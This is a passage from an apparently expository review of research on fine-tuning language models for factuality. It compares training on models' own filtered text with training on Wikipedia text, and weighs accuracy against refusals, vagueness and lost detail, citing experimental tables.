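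Setting α to 16 doubles the learned change before it is added to the original matrix. The other main settings were a peak learning rate of 0.0003, 500 training steps and 16 sequences per step, with several training texts packed into each sequence. Newman and colleagues chose the rank, learning rate and number of steps using biographies they had held back, then used the same settings for plots and medical terms. They repeated the random parts of the procedure with three seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

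Wikipedia provided only one text per subject, compared with ten from the model, so Newman and colleagues trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps. The model therefore saw each Wikipedia paragraph far more often than any generated one. This repetition may explain some of the difference between the two sources, since Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did most of their harm late in training, once a model had memorised them. It can't explain differences between filters applied to the model's own text, because the model trained for the same number of steps on each filtered version.

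### Errors added by splitting and merging

Even a claim that passes the filter can change before it reaches the training set. To measure this, Newman and colleagues ran the test subjects' biographies through the procedure and checked the rebuilt paragraphs with MiniCheck. Perfect splitting and merging would have scored 100%. Mistral's biographies scored 94.4% and Llama's scored 92.7%.

Newman and colleagues examined 20 of the rebuilt biographies that contained errors and attributed the errors in five to details invented during merging. If that share is typical, merging adds between one and two unsupported claims per hundred, though 20 cases allow only a rough estimate. Other errors can arise when the procedure cuts a sentence in the wrong place or the splitter adds something to a claim. MiniCheck may also reject a claim it accepted earlier, only because the wording has changed.

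This test only checks claims that remain after merging, so it would miss any that were dropped. Newman and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the merging after noticing that Mistral and Llama-2-7B-Chat tended to leave claims out. The merged prose can still be awkward. One training biography calls Barack Obama "an American and former politician", probably because the model joined two separate claims.

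Becker and colleagues found similar problems in a newer procedure that uses GPT-5 mini, a much stronger model, to edit human-written answers. Their filter rejected a general definition of large language models in an answer about ChatGPT. The rewriter removed the definition but also deleted a sentence about what ChatGPT can do, although the filter had accepted every claim in that sentence. Another answer originally included a question about whether the user wanted to know more about Haddaway's song "What Is Love". The rewritten question referred only to "the song".

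The rewriter can also keep a sentence by making it vaguer. One answer used the claim that woodchucks eat up to a pound of vegetation a day to estimate how much wood a woodchuck would chuck. After the filter rejected that figure, the rewriter changed "1 pound of wood" to "a modest amount of wood". Among the answers that didn't become refusals, the median answer kept 97% of its original length after rewriting, and about a third had no claims removed.

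## How far do unsupported claims fall, and what do the answers lose?

All three models in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reached their highest factuality after training on their own text with the internal filter. The table compares the chat models as their developers released them with these fine-tuned versions:

| Task | Model | Factuality | Claims per answer | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
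| Biographies | Mistral | 29.6% → 76.6% | 63.1 → 10.5 | 1.2% → 29.3% |
| Biographies | Gemma | 25.5% → 62.1% | 47.0 → 8.1 | 0% → 49.4% |
| Biographies | Llama | 31.6% → 65.9% | 78.1 → 12.7 | 0% → 11.9% |
| Plots | Mistral | 13.6% → 70.9% | 10.0 → 7.7 | 0% → 32.2% |
| Plots | Gemma | 28.7% → 52.3% | 35.7 → 9.9 | 0% → 4.6% |
| Plots | Llama | 47.4% → 59.2% | 21.1 → 8.8 | 0% → 7.4% |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6% → 68.8% | 66.4 → 9.3 | 0% → 18.3% |
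| Medical terms | Gemma | 43.6% → 60.7% | 23.9 → 7.5 | 0% → 4.3% |
| Medical terms | Llama | 33.2% → 65.1% | 68.3 → 9.2 | 0% → 17.5% |

Factuality rose by 12 to 57 points, but 23% to 48% of the claims still lacked support. Answers shrank to about 8 to 13 claims, regardless of their original length, and the models began to refuse requests they had nearly always answered before.

Factuality varied little across the three random seeds, with standard deviations below four points, but refusal rates varied much more. Mistral's refusal rate on medical terms averaged 18.3% with a standard deviation of 17.4 points, so one run may have refused almost nothing and another more than a third of the requests. A developer who follows this recipe can predict factuality fairly well, but not the refusal rate.

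### From percentages to claims

Multiplying factuality by the number of claims gives a rough count of what an average answer contains:

| Task | Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 18.7 → 8.0 | 44.4 → 2.5 |
| Biographies | Gemma | 12.0 → 5.0 | 35.0 → 3.1 |
| Biographies | Llama | 24.7 → 8.4 | 53.4 → 4.3 |
| Plots | Mistral | 1.4 → 5.5 | 8.6 → 2.2 |
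| Plots | Gemma | 10.2 → 5.2 | 25.5 → 4.7 |
| Plots | Llama | 10.0 → 5.2 | 11.1 → 3.6 |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 23.0 → 6.4 | 43.4 → 2.9 |
| Medical terms | Gemma | 10.4 → 4.6 | 13.5 → 3.0 |
| Medical terms | Llama | 22.7 → 6.0 | 45.6 → 3.2 |

These counts are approximate because each is the product of two averages. If longer answers are less accurate, the counts of supported claims are too high, because factuality gives every answer the same weight.

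A typical Mistral biography lost about 42 unsupported claims and 11 supported ones, or about four to one. Deleting claims at random from the original biographies would have removed only 2.4 unsupported claims for each supported one. Llama's plot summaries had the lowest ratio, 1.6 to one, compared with 1.1 to one for random deletion.

The losses are larger when refusals are included. For every 100 biography requests, the original Mistral produced about 1,850 supported claims and 4,390 unsupported ones. The fine-tuned version refused 29 of the requests and produced about 570 supported and 170 unsupported claims in the other 71 biographies. Unsupported claims therefore fell by 96%, and supported claims by 69%.

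Mistral's plot summaries are the exception. Their average number of supported claims rose from about 1.4 to 5.5, although the fine-tuning covered different titles and so could hardly have taught the model these plots. The low starting score also looks suspicious because, in the same experiment, Newman and colleagues trained Mistral only on filtered biographies and then asked it for plots, and 59.7% of its claims had support. Its summaries still averaged ten claims, and it refused only 2.5% of the requests. Mistral must therefore have known much more about these books and films than its original score suggests. Perhaps its original summaries were written in a way that made them hard to split into claims and check. Whatever the reason, its 57-point gain, the largest in the experiment, is a poor measure of how much less it invents.

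Verifier errors also make the biography counts uncertain. After the earlier correction for MiniCheck's mistakes, between 15% and 19% of Mistral's claims were supported before fine-tuning, and between 86% and 90% afterwards. An original biography therefore had nine to 12 supported claims and a fine-tuned one about nine, so the model may have lost very few supported claims. But between 10% and 30% of the claims that Wikipedia doesn't support may be true, and the original biographies contained over 50 such claims. Allowing for both verifier errors and true claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, a typical biography lost between about 37% and 64% of its true claims, a range that includes the uncorrected figure of 57%.

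### How much comes from shorter text?

Some of the gain may come from refusals and shorter answers rather than from a better choice of claims. Refusals would have had the largest effect if, before fine-tuning, Mistral's biographies of the people it later refused to write about had contained no supported claims. Leaving those biographies out would then raise the average from 29.6% to about 41%, well short of 76.6%. For Gemma, which refused half of its biography requests, the same calculation gives about 50%, so refusals could account for up to 25 points of its 37-point gain.

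The models trained on randomly chosen claims show the effect of shorter training text:

| Task | Model | Original factuality | After random selection | After internal filter | Refusals, random | Refusals, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 29.6% | 53.4% | 76.6% | 28.5% | 29.3% |
| Biographies | Gemma | 25.5% | 43.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 49.4% |
| Biographies | Llama | 31.6% | 42.2% | 65.9% | 5.6% | 11.9% |
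| Plots | Mistral | 13.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 32.2% |
| Plots | Gemma | 28.7% | 34.5% | 52.3% | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| Plots | Llama | 47.4% | 50.5% | 59.2% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6% | 41.1% | 68.8% | 5.5% | 18.3% |
| Medical terms | Gemma | 43.6% | 47.9% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Medical terms | Llama | 33.2% | 41.2% | 65.1% | 9.1% | 17.5% |

On biographies, random selection produced about half of the full gain for Mistral and Gemma and a third for Llama. On medical terms, it produced only a fifth to a quarter, so most of the improvement there came from choosing the right claims. On plots, it produced about a quarter of the gain for Gemma and Llama. It produced two-thirds for Mistral, but the model refused two-thirds of the requests.

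Those refusals suggest that random selection tests more than the effect of length. The filters still determine how many claims each training text contains, so the model can learn to write less about unfamiliar subjects even when the claims are chosen at random. Shortening every text by the same amount might have raised factuality less.

Shorter answers could also have helped the internal filter a little. Mistral's medical answers averaged 9.3 claims after the internal filter and 12.7 after random selection. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length by itself in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, then checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. The share of claims that were supported fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

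Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for this decline. The first was that early errors lead to later ones, as Min and colleagues had suggested. They changed the facts in the opening sentence, for example by giving Harrison Ford the wrong birth date, and let GPT-4o continue. The supported share of the following sentences hardly moved, from 90.8% to 91.2%. The second was that a long text distracts the model. But when they made GPT-4o write a longer section on a person's early life before a fixed-length section on the person's career, the supported share of the career section stayed at about 92.5%.

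Their third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it has learned well, fits best. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on early life and another 400 on career, 86.0% of its claims were supported. When it split each 400-word text between the two topics, keeping the total length the same, 88.3% were supported.

This would explain why even random shortening helps. A model with room for only ten claims can give the ones it is most likely to get right. Mistral can recall fewer facts than GPT-4o, so it probably runs out of accurate claims much sooner and gains more from stopping early. But the pattern may not hold for every kind of text, because in Newman and colleagues' data, whether later claims were more or less accurate than earlier ones depended partly on the task.

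The claim counts are the clearest evidence that the internal filter does more than shorten answers. For every 100 biography requests, Mistral produced about 480 supported and 420 unsupported claims after random selection, compared with 570 and 170 after the internal filter. On medical terms, Llama produced about 500 supported claims with either kind of training, but its unsupported claims fell from 720 to 270 with the internal filter. In eight of the nine comparisons, the internal filter reduced the number of unsupported claims while supported claims held about steady or rose. In the ninth, Mistral's plot summaries, both numbers rose because the model answered twice as many requests.

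### What the remaining claims say

"She was born" and "she discovered a new species of moss in 1904" each count as one claim, though the second is more informative. Newman and colleagues therefore had two people rate 100 biographies by the fine-tuned Mistral for detail. A biography scored 0 if it was a refusal or contained only trivial information, 1 if it was vague or clumsy, and 2 if it was solid and detailed. The average score was 0.95, and the raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

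Some of the lowest-rated biographies contain almost no information about their subjects. One reads, in full, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Wentzel was a physicist, and the W in the WKB approximation, a standard method in quantum mechanics, stands for his name. Another reads "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." Eberhard was the German military commander in Kyiv during the Babyn Yar massacre. A biography of Max Schreck that scored 1 mentions his move from theatre to film but not his role as the vampire in *Nosferatu*.

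Seventeen of the 100 replies were refusals, and the other 83 had an average score of 1.145. Both raters gave 71% of the biographies a score of at least 1, and 37% a score of 2. These percentages fit the averages only if they refer to the 83 biographies the model wrote. So about 31 of the 100 requests produced a biography that both raters found detailed, and about 41 produced either a refusal or a biography that at least one rater considered trivial.

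The sample may also have been easier than usual for the model. The model refused 17% of these requests, compared with 29% across the whole test, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce. At a 29% refusal rate, the average score would have been about 0.81.

The raters ignored accuracy, so a high score doesn't mean a biography is informative. Both published examples that scored 2 contain errors. One says the painter Nicolas Poussin was born in Paris, but he came from Normandy. The other says Emily Warren Roebling, who helped build the Brooklyn Bridge, died at 77, but she was 59. The original Mistral would probably have scored close to 2, even though only 30% of its claims had support, since Newman and colleagues describe its biographies as always quite detailed.

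### Is saying less an improvement?

The random-selection test answers the objection that fine-tuning only made the models write less. A harder objection is that the fine-tuned models tell users less about the person they asked about. VeriScore's F1, which rewards both accuracy and the number of supported claims, gives one estimate of this loss. Whether fine-tuning improves the score depends on how much users want to know. With Song and colleagues' target of 26 supported claims for a biography, Mistral's average answer would score about 0.42 before fine-tuning and 0.44 afterwards, but if refusals score zero, the original model would score higher, at 0.41 against 0.31. With a target of ten supported claims, the fine-tuned model would score higher even with refusals at zero, at 0.56 against 0.45.

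Counting missing information changes other comparisons too. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which measures both accuracy and coverage, found that GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy of the tested models on LongFact questions, but the highest coverage and the best combined score.

Newman and colleagues reply that vagueness isn't necessarily bad, because a vague biography still tells the reader something, unlike a refusal. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, offer a way to measure how much. They ask how far a statement narrows down the people it could describe:

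information = 1 − log(number of people the statement fits) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. "Was born" fits everyone and scores zero. By this measure, the biography of Wentzel contains almost no information, although a fact-checker would find no errors in it.

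Goren and colleagues also tested whether making a doubtful claim vaguer is better than deleting it. In their method, a model first splits its answer into claims and assigns a confidence level to each one. For every claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes increasingly vague versions, ending with no claim at all. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, and the model combines the resulting claims into a new text. For example, if the claim that someone was born in London falls below the threshold, the model might write "born in England" instead.

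They compared making claims vaguer with deleting them, using a score that combines the error rates at different levels of retained information. On biographies, making claims vaguer scored 21% lower (better) than deletion on average across five models, and 36% lower for GPT-5.2. Human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though how strongly depended on the model that wrote them.

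This is good evidence that a model's vagueness can match its uncertainty, but the fine-tuned Mistral often seems vaguer than it needs to be. It wrote less than half as many supported claims per biography as before, so by the uncorrected counts it left out many things it could have got right. It probably also knew that Schreck was in *Nosferatu*. The design of the experiment may be part of the reason, because Newman and colleagues kept the training texts equally long by discarding claims that had passed the filters. A developer who wanted fuller answers could skip that step.

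Refusals, similarly, help only if the model declines requests it would have answered inaccurately. Newman and colleagues don't report how accurate the original biographies were for the people whom the fine-tuned models refused to describe. They also warn that a model may know less about people of some genders or races and so learn to refuse requests about them more often. An average abstention rate wouldn't show this difference between groups.

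Even so, the fine-tuned Mistral is probably the better choice for someone who can't check its answers, because most of the claims in its biographies are now supported. The case for using it to explain medical terms is weaker, because telling a patient only that treatments exist is accurate but of little use.

A larger model also made fewer errors but gave less correct information. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method for base models. The method splits a model's own answers into fragments and uses a second model, with access to a reference text, to find the wrong ones. It removes wrong fragments from biographies. In mathematics and other step-by-step answers, it cuts the text at the first error and adds "Unsure from here". The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming. On average,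 87% of the fragments it wrote were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained only a quarter of the correct fragments that a full answer needs, about half as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. For a full answer of ten fragments, that means roughly 2.5 right and 0.4 wrong, instead of 4.7 right and 4.5 wrong.

The same researchers tried a cruder control than random selection, cutting fragments from the end of training answers until the average length matched, regardless of what the model knew about each subject. On biographies, the resulting model gave less than 5% of the correct fragments needed, so training on shorter text alone can leave a model's answers with almost no useful content.

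GPT-5 also compared answers from the original Llama model with those from a less strict version of HALT. It preferred the HALT model's answers for 66% of the biographies, but for only 42% to 45% of the prompts in the other three subjects. A biography is still useful with some facts missing, but a solution that stops halfway often isn't. GPT-5's preferences may differ from people's, and the comparison doesn't include plots.

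### Letting the user choose

The best balance between accuracy and detail depends on the reader, so some researchers have tried to make it adjustable. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the models in Newman and colleagues' experiment, to accept an accuracy target with each request. The user asks for a biography and tells the model to include only information it is, say, 90% confident in. The answer meets the target if at least 90% of its claims have support.

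The training examples come from biographies the model itself wrote. GPT-4 splits each biography into claims, and Mistral's confidence in each claim is the probability it gives to the word "True" when judging whether the claim is true. The procedure then deletes the claims with the lowest probability, one at a time, until an external check shows that the remaining text meets the target. Gong, Chen and colleagues repeated this for targets from 10% to 100% and produced 3,302 examples from biographies of 450 people.

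A strict target can remove many supported claims, as the invented biography of Ragna Stolpevik shows. Suppose that Mistral's confidence in each claim equals the internal-filter score in the earlier example. Five of the eight claims are supported. Removing the two with the lowest confidence, about her first paper and her year of death, leaves five supported claims out of six, or 83%, which meets a target of 80%. Meeting a target of 90% also requires removing the false claim that she came from Bergen. Mistral's confidence in that claim is higher than in the claims about her birth year, the lichens and the mosses, so those three supported claims are removed first. The training biography is left with only the claim that she was a Norwegian botanist.

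Gong, Chen and colleagues tested the model on the 183 people from the original FActScore study. The table shows the percentage of biographies that met each target:

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned model, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

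Fine-tuning helped most at the strictest setting, where about 43 biographies contained no unsupported claims, compared with none before. At the 80% target, the improvement was about five biographies and could easily be chance. Telling the original model to be more accurate didn't help.

The control is still unreliable, because the fine-tuned model missed its target more than three-quarters of the time. A biography with no unsupported claims also meets a 90% target, so a user who wants 90% accuracy is more likely to get it by asking for 100%, which succeeds at least 23.6% of the time, than by asking for 90%, which succeeds 12.6% of the time. An answer can also meet the target without being useful. For example, a biography that said only that its subject was born would meet any target. Gong, Chen and colleagues measure length separately, and at a given level of accuracy the fine-tuned model's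 biographies contained somewhat more claims than those of the original model with the same instruction, though the count includes wrong and trivial claims.

Goren and colleagues set the balance without retraining the model. They run their method on a set of test prompts, check the results and choose the confidence threshold that should give the desired error rate. In repeated trials that used 30% of the prompts to choose the threshold, the average error rate on the remaining prompts was close to the target. An average target is easier to meet than the goal in *Factuality on Demand*, because some answers can be much worse than the target if others are better. Their method also needs several extra rounds of writing and scoring for every answer.

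With HALT, the developer chooses the balance and must train a separate model for each setting. A variant avoids part of the trade-off by keeping the doubtful fragments and marking them as uncertain, so that readers can decide whether to use them. It worked for mathematics, medical questions and programming. The researchers didn't try it on biographies, because a model could add an unlimited number of uncertain statements about a person's life.

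## Why did a model's own text train it better than verified text?

Two comparisons in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* go against the idea that more accurate training text makes a more accurate model. The models reached higher factuality after training on their own externally filtered text than after training on Wikipedia text, which Newman and colleagues treat as entirely correct. They did better still with their own internally filtered text, although MiniCheck found more unsupported claims in it. The table shows the factuality of each model's answers after each kind of training:

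| Task | Model | Wikipedia text | Wikipedia text, internal filter | Own text, external filter | Own text, internal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 54.9% | 66.9% | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| Biographies | Gemma | 36.2% | 42.6% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| Biographies | Llama | 32.9% | – | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Plots | Mistral | 34.4% | 64.8% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Plots | Gemma | 21.4% | 36.9% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
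| Plots | Llama | 25.8% | 37.3% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Medical terms | Mistral | 56.8% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| Medical terms | Gemma | 44.1% | 54.8% | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| Medical terms | Llama | 48.9% | 54.7% | 57.9% | 65.1% |

Models trained on their own text, filtered externally, scored 4 to 33 points higher on factuality than models trained on Wikipedia text. The gap was widest on plots, where training on Wikipedia summaries lowered Llama's factuality from 47.4% to 25.8% and Gemma's from 28.7% to 21.4%. Replacing the external filter with the internal one added another 0.1 to 8 points, most on medical terms and least on plots.

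In six of the nine combinations of model and task, training on randomly chosen, unchecked claims from the model's own answers gave higher factuality than training on Wikipedia text, by 4 to 25 points. Most of those claims probably had no support, since most claims in the original answers had none. On medical terms, however, Wikipedia text beat random selection by 16 points for Mistral and 8 for Llama. So the accuracy of the training text matters, but something else mattered more on plots and most of the biographies.

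### How accurate was the internally filtered text?

MiniCheck accepted 79% to 86% of the claims in the internally filtered biographies, 75% to 80% in the medical paragraphs and 64% to 84% in the plot summaries. Externally filtered text scores 100% by definition, so the internal filter seems to have produced better models even though more of the claims in its text failed MiniCheck.

For biographies, the model's own text may have been no worse than the verified text. The claims that Mistral's internal filter kept scored 85.6% on MiniCheck, which agreed with human labels about 83% of the time. If MiniCheck accepts only 83% of supported claims, a flawless biography would score 83%. The externally filtered text still contains unsupported claims. A probe trained on MiniCheck's labels can be more accurate than the labels, because a simple classifier can't learn scattered mistakes that follow no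 pattern.

Some of the published examples count against this favourable reading. Newman and colleagues list claims that only one of the two filters accepted. For Karl Georg von Raumer, the claims that only the internal filter accepted are true but trivial, such as that he published books. For George Washington, they include the false claim "His mother remarried". The internally filtered biographies were probably more accurate than their scores suggest, but it's unclear whether they were more accurate than the externally filtered ones.

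### Matching what the model already knows

Newman and colleagues argue that training text works best when the model already believes it, meaning that the model's probe classifies the claims as supported. A model's own answers should contain fewer facts unfamiliar to the model than Wikipedia text does, and the internal filter removes many of the model's guesses.

Their best evidence comes from applying the probes to Wikipedia text. If every claim in that text is correct, removing some can't make it more accurate. Yet factuality rose by 6 to 30 points in all eight combinations that produced a result.

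This comparison has problems. The filtered and unfiltered versions of a plot summary could cover different parts of the story. It's also unclear what the Wikipedia probes learned, because an article should nearly always support the claims taken from it, which would leave few unsupported examples to learn from. The probe that rejected every claim in Llama's Wikipedia biographies can't have been a good measure of the model's knowledge, because the training subjects included Barack Obama, and Llama's knowledge surely includes his presidency.

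Much of the gap between the two sources also remained after filtering. Across the eight combinations, the models' own text led by 19 points on average with the external filter, and by 12 points when both sources had passed the internal filter. Some of the remaining gap may come from the much longer training on Wikipedia text.

If unfamiliar facts do the harm, the internal filter should help most with rarely mentioned subjects. Newman and colleagues counted how often each test subject appears in RedPajama, an open text collection that stands in for the models' unpublished pretraining data. They then sorted the subjects into quarters. The table shows how many points the internal filter gained over the external one on the models' own text, averaged over the three models:

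| Test subjects | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 13.0 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Second quarter | 15.2 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Most common quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 | 8.4 |

The prediction holds for biographies, where gains are about three times as large in the rarer half as in the most common quarter, but not for medical terms. The biography gains average 11 points, twice the gain in the main results, and Newman and colleagues don't explain the difference. A filter that taught models to be vague would also produce the largest gains on the subjects they know least about.

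Becker and colleagues tested the explanation more directly, using human-written answers. For each claim that required knowledge, they asked the Qwen 3 base model five differently worded questions. They counted the claim as known if answers to at least two questions matched it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. They then made three training sets with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied the share of known claims:

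| Known claims in training answers | Biography requests refused, out of 500 | Biography claims supported | WildHalu claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Training only on known claims clearly helped, but a half-known mixture was no better than one with no known claims. If each unfamiliar claim did a little harm, we would expect the half-known mixture to do better. Perhaps the model learns to refuse only when refusals in the training set reliably go with missing knowledge. The other two sets also contained many answers full of unfamiliar claims. The caution reduced the number of supported claims in the biographies, from 3,680 for the model trained on no known claims to 2,679 for the model trained only on known ones.

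Most of the change in that experiment came with a jump in refusals. In Newman and colleagues' biographies and plot summaries, refusal rates under the internal and external filters differed by no more than six points, so refusals can't explain much of the internal filter's lead.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the same Llama 2 7B base model write biographies of 500 people both from memory and with retrieved documents. The documents raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. But a copy fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents scored 35.7, while a copy fine-tuned on those written from memory scored 37.9. Both copies produced about 13 correct facts per biography, but the first made about two more errors.

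The same model wrote both sets, so a difference between human and machine style can hardly explain this result. But the gap is only about two points on 183 test people and could be due to chance. It's also much smaller than most of the gaps between Wikipedia and the models' own text, which suggests that unfamiliar facts only partly explain those larger gaps.

### Recall and truth

"Belief" may be the wrong word for what the probes detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. To sort its mistakes, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. A large change meant the model had relied on associations with the name, as it might when placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago instead of Honolulu. If the change was small, the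 name had little influence on the answer.

Existing detection methods were fairly good at identifying mistakes that had little to do with the name, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. For mistakes based on associations, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, true or false. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also interprets its hidden-state scores as signs of familiarity rather than truth.

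If the same holds for Newman and colleagues' probes, the internal filter removes guesses about obscure people but keeps confident errors about famous ones, and the fine-tuned model repeats those errors. The fine-tuned Mistral's claim that Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2002 may be an example, since France held a presidential election that year.

### Shorter and vaguer claims

Claims that passed the internal filter were shorter in all nine combinations, averaging 5.7 to 7.6 words, compared with 6.3 to 8.0 for the external filter. They also tended to be vaguer. The Wikipedia training text on actinic keratosis gives the risk of a lesion turning into cancer as up to 20%. After the internal filter, it mentions only that there is a risk. The vaguer statement is much easier to get right, so a model trained to write this way can score higher without learning more facts.

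In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) deliberately use vagueness to make answers more accurate. Their method samples many answers to a question, groups them by meaning and writes a claim broad enough to cover several groups. If a model's answers for the date of Brexit include 2019 and 2020, the claim might cover both years. Their model with seven billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions when the grader accepted less specific answers. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness alone can make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting how specific claims are as well as how many have support.

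Newman and colleagues controlled the number of claims in each training text but not how much information each claim contains, so their experiment doesn't exclude this explanation. Their human ratings of detail can't confirm or exclude it, because they cover only the model trained on internally filtered text.

Two facts suggest that vagueness isn't the whole explanation. MiniCheck tends to reject vague claims even when they are true, which should lower the scores of vaguer answers. The gains also don't follow the differences in claim length, though length is a crude measure of vagueness. Llama's internally accepted medical claims were only 0.12 words shorter on average than its externally accepted ones, yet factuality rose by 7 points. Its plot claims were 0.47 words shorter, but factuality rose by only 0.1 points.

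### Short answers

A short answer to a trivia question leaves little room for vagueness. Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment on TriviaQA with two of the models:

| Training | Mistral: correct when it answered | Mistral: refused | Llama: correct when it answered | Llama: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Reference answers | 44.2% | 0% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Reference answers, internal filter | 56.2% | 42.5% | 53.5% | 73.9% |
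| Own answers, external filter | 72.9% | 19.0% | 65.8% | 54.0% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 71.0% | 21.8% | 64.8% | 60.7% |

On short answers, the external filter did better than the internal one by only one or two points, and Mistral's results varied by more than that between runs. Newman and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of the training data may matter more for short answers. The result also fits the idea that the internal filter's lead on longer text depends on vaguer claims. Alternatively, MiniCheck's mistakes may make the external filter less effective on long text, since comparing a short answer with a known one is presumably easier.

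Training on reference answers made both models more than 20 points less accurate without making them refuse any questions, a loss that vagueness can't explain. Training on their own answers avoided that loss but made them refuse many questions. With the external filter, Mistral answered about 59 of every 100 questions correctly, compared with 44 after training on reference answers. Llama refused so often that it answered only 30 correctly, compared with 40.

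### One verifier in three roles

MiniCheck selects the claims for the external filter, supplies the labels for the probes and scores the final answers. A model might learn to write claims that MiniCheck accepts, whether or not the reference text supports them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a related bias in language models that judge other models' answers. By its measure, the bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had also written the training data, 8.9% when the writer and judge came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family.

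This bias could favour a model's own text over Wikipedia text, because MiniCheck helped select the claims only in the model's own text. It can't explain why randomly chosen claims also beat Wikipedia text in most cases. It also probably doesn't explain the internal filter's lead, since the external filter uses MiniCheck's scores directly and should benefit more. Still, Amatya and colleagues compared five other training methods and found that changing the judge moved scores more than any of the methods did, so a lead of a few points might disappear with a different verifier.

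### Familiar wording and repetition

A model may also learn better from wording it would have used itself. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages in its manual. They had Llama and GPT-4o each write training examples for the same passages, and measured how predictable each example was to Llama. They then made two training sets, one with more predictable examples and one with less predictable ones, each half from Llama and half from GPT-4o. Training on the more predictable set led to a FActScore of 91.0%, compared with 88.3% for the other. The manual supplied the facts, so this difference probably had little to do with what the model remembered.

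Newman and colleagues used the same models to split and merge text from both sources, which reduced differences in wording, and they saw no clear difference in quality. Style is therefore unlikely to explain gaps of 20 or 30 points, though it could account for a few points.

The models' own text was also more repetitive than Wikipedia text, which Newman and colleagues measured partly by how well it compresses. They consider the differences too small to matter, but no experiment controls for them. For Mistral and Llama, ranking each task's training sets by compressibility gives almost the same order as ranking them by the factuality they produced. This may simply be because familiar, vague claims repeat the same phrases. Random selection draws on the same answers, so its text is probably about as repetitive. It still gave factuality 7 to 20 points below the external filter, so repetition can't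 explain most of what filtering adds.

### From plots to biographies

If fine-tuning teaches a general way of answering, it should also help with subjects outside the training set. Newman and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama on one kind of text and tested them on the other two. These are the results for the models' own text with the internal filter:

| Tested on | Trained on | Mistral factuality | Mistral refusals | Llama factuality | Llama refusals |
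|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Plots | 68.6% | 44.5% | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Biographies | Medical terms | 56.8% | 3.1% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Plots | Biographies | 59.7% | 2.5% | 53.2% | 0.5% |
| Plots | Medical terms | 54.1% | 0.7% | 46.4% | 14.7% |
| Medical terms | Biographies | 53.6% | 0% | 49.2% | 0% |
| Medical terms | Plots | 52.0% | 0.7% | 45.2% | 0.4% |

Factuality rose above the original model's level in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Llama's plot summaries, whose factuality fell by one point after medical training. Mistral wrote more accurate biographies after training on its own plot summaries (68.6%) than after training on Wikipedia biographies (54.9%), although training on its own biographies worked best (76.6%).

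Mistral can't have learned much about the people in the test from plot summaries, so the gain must come from how it answers. Some of the gain surely comes from saying less, since the biographies shrank from 63 claims to 14 and the model refused 44.5% of the requests. The transfer test didn't include a model trained on randomly chosen claims, so it can't separate the effect of shorter answers from the effect of choosing better claims. The internal filter beat the external one in 11 of the 12 cases, but by less than two points in six of them.

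Mistral's explanations of medical terms kept more detail after training on biographies than after medical training, but they also contained more unsupported claims. After training on biographies, they averaged 24 claims, of which about 13 had support and 11 did not. After medical training, they averaged nine, of which about six had support and three did not.

### Who gets refused

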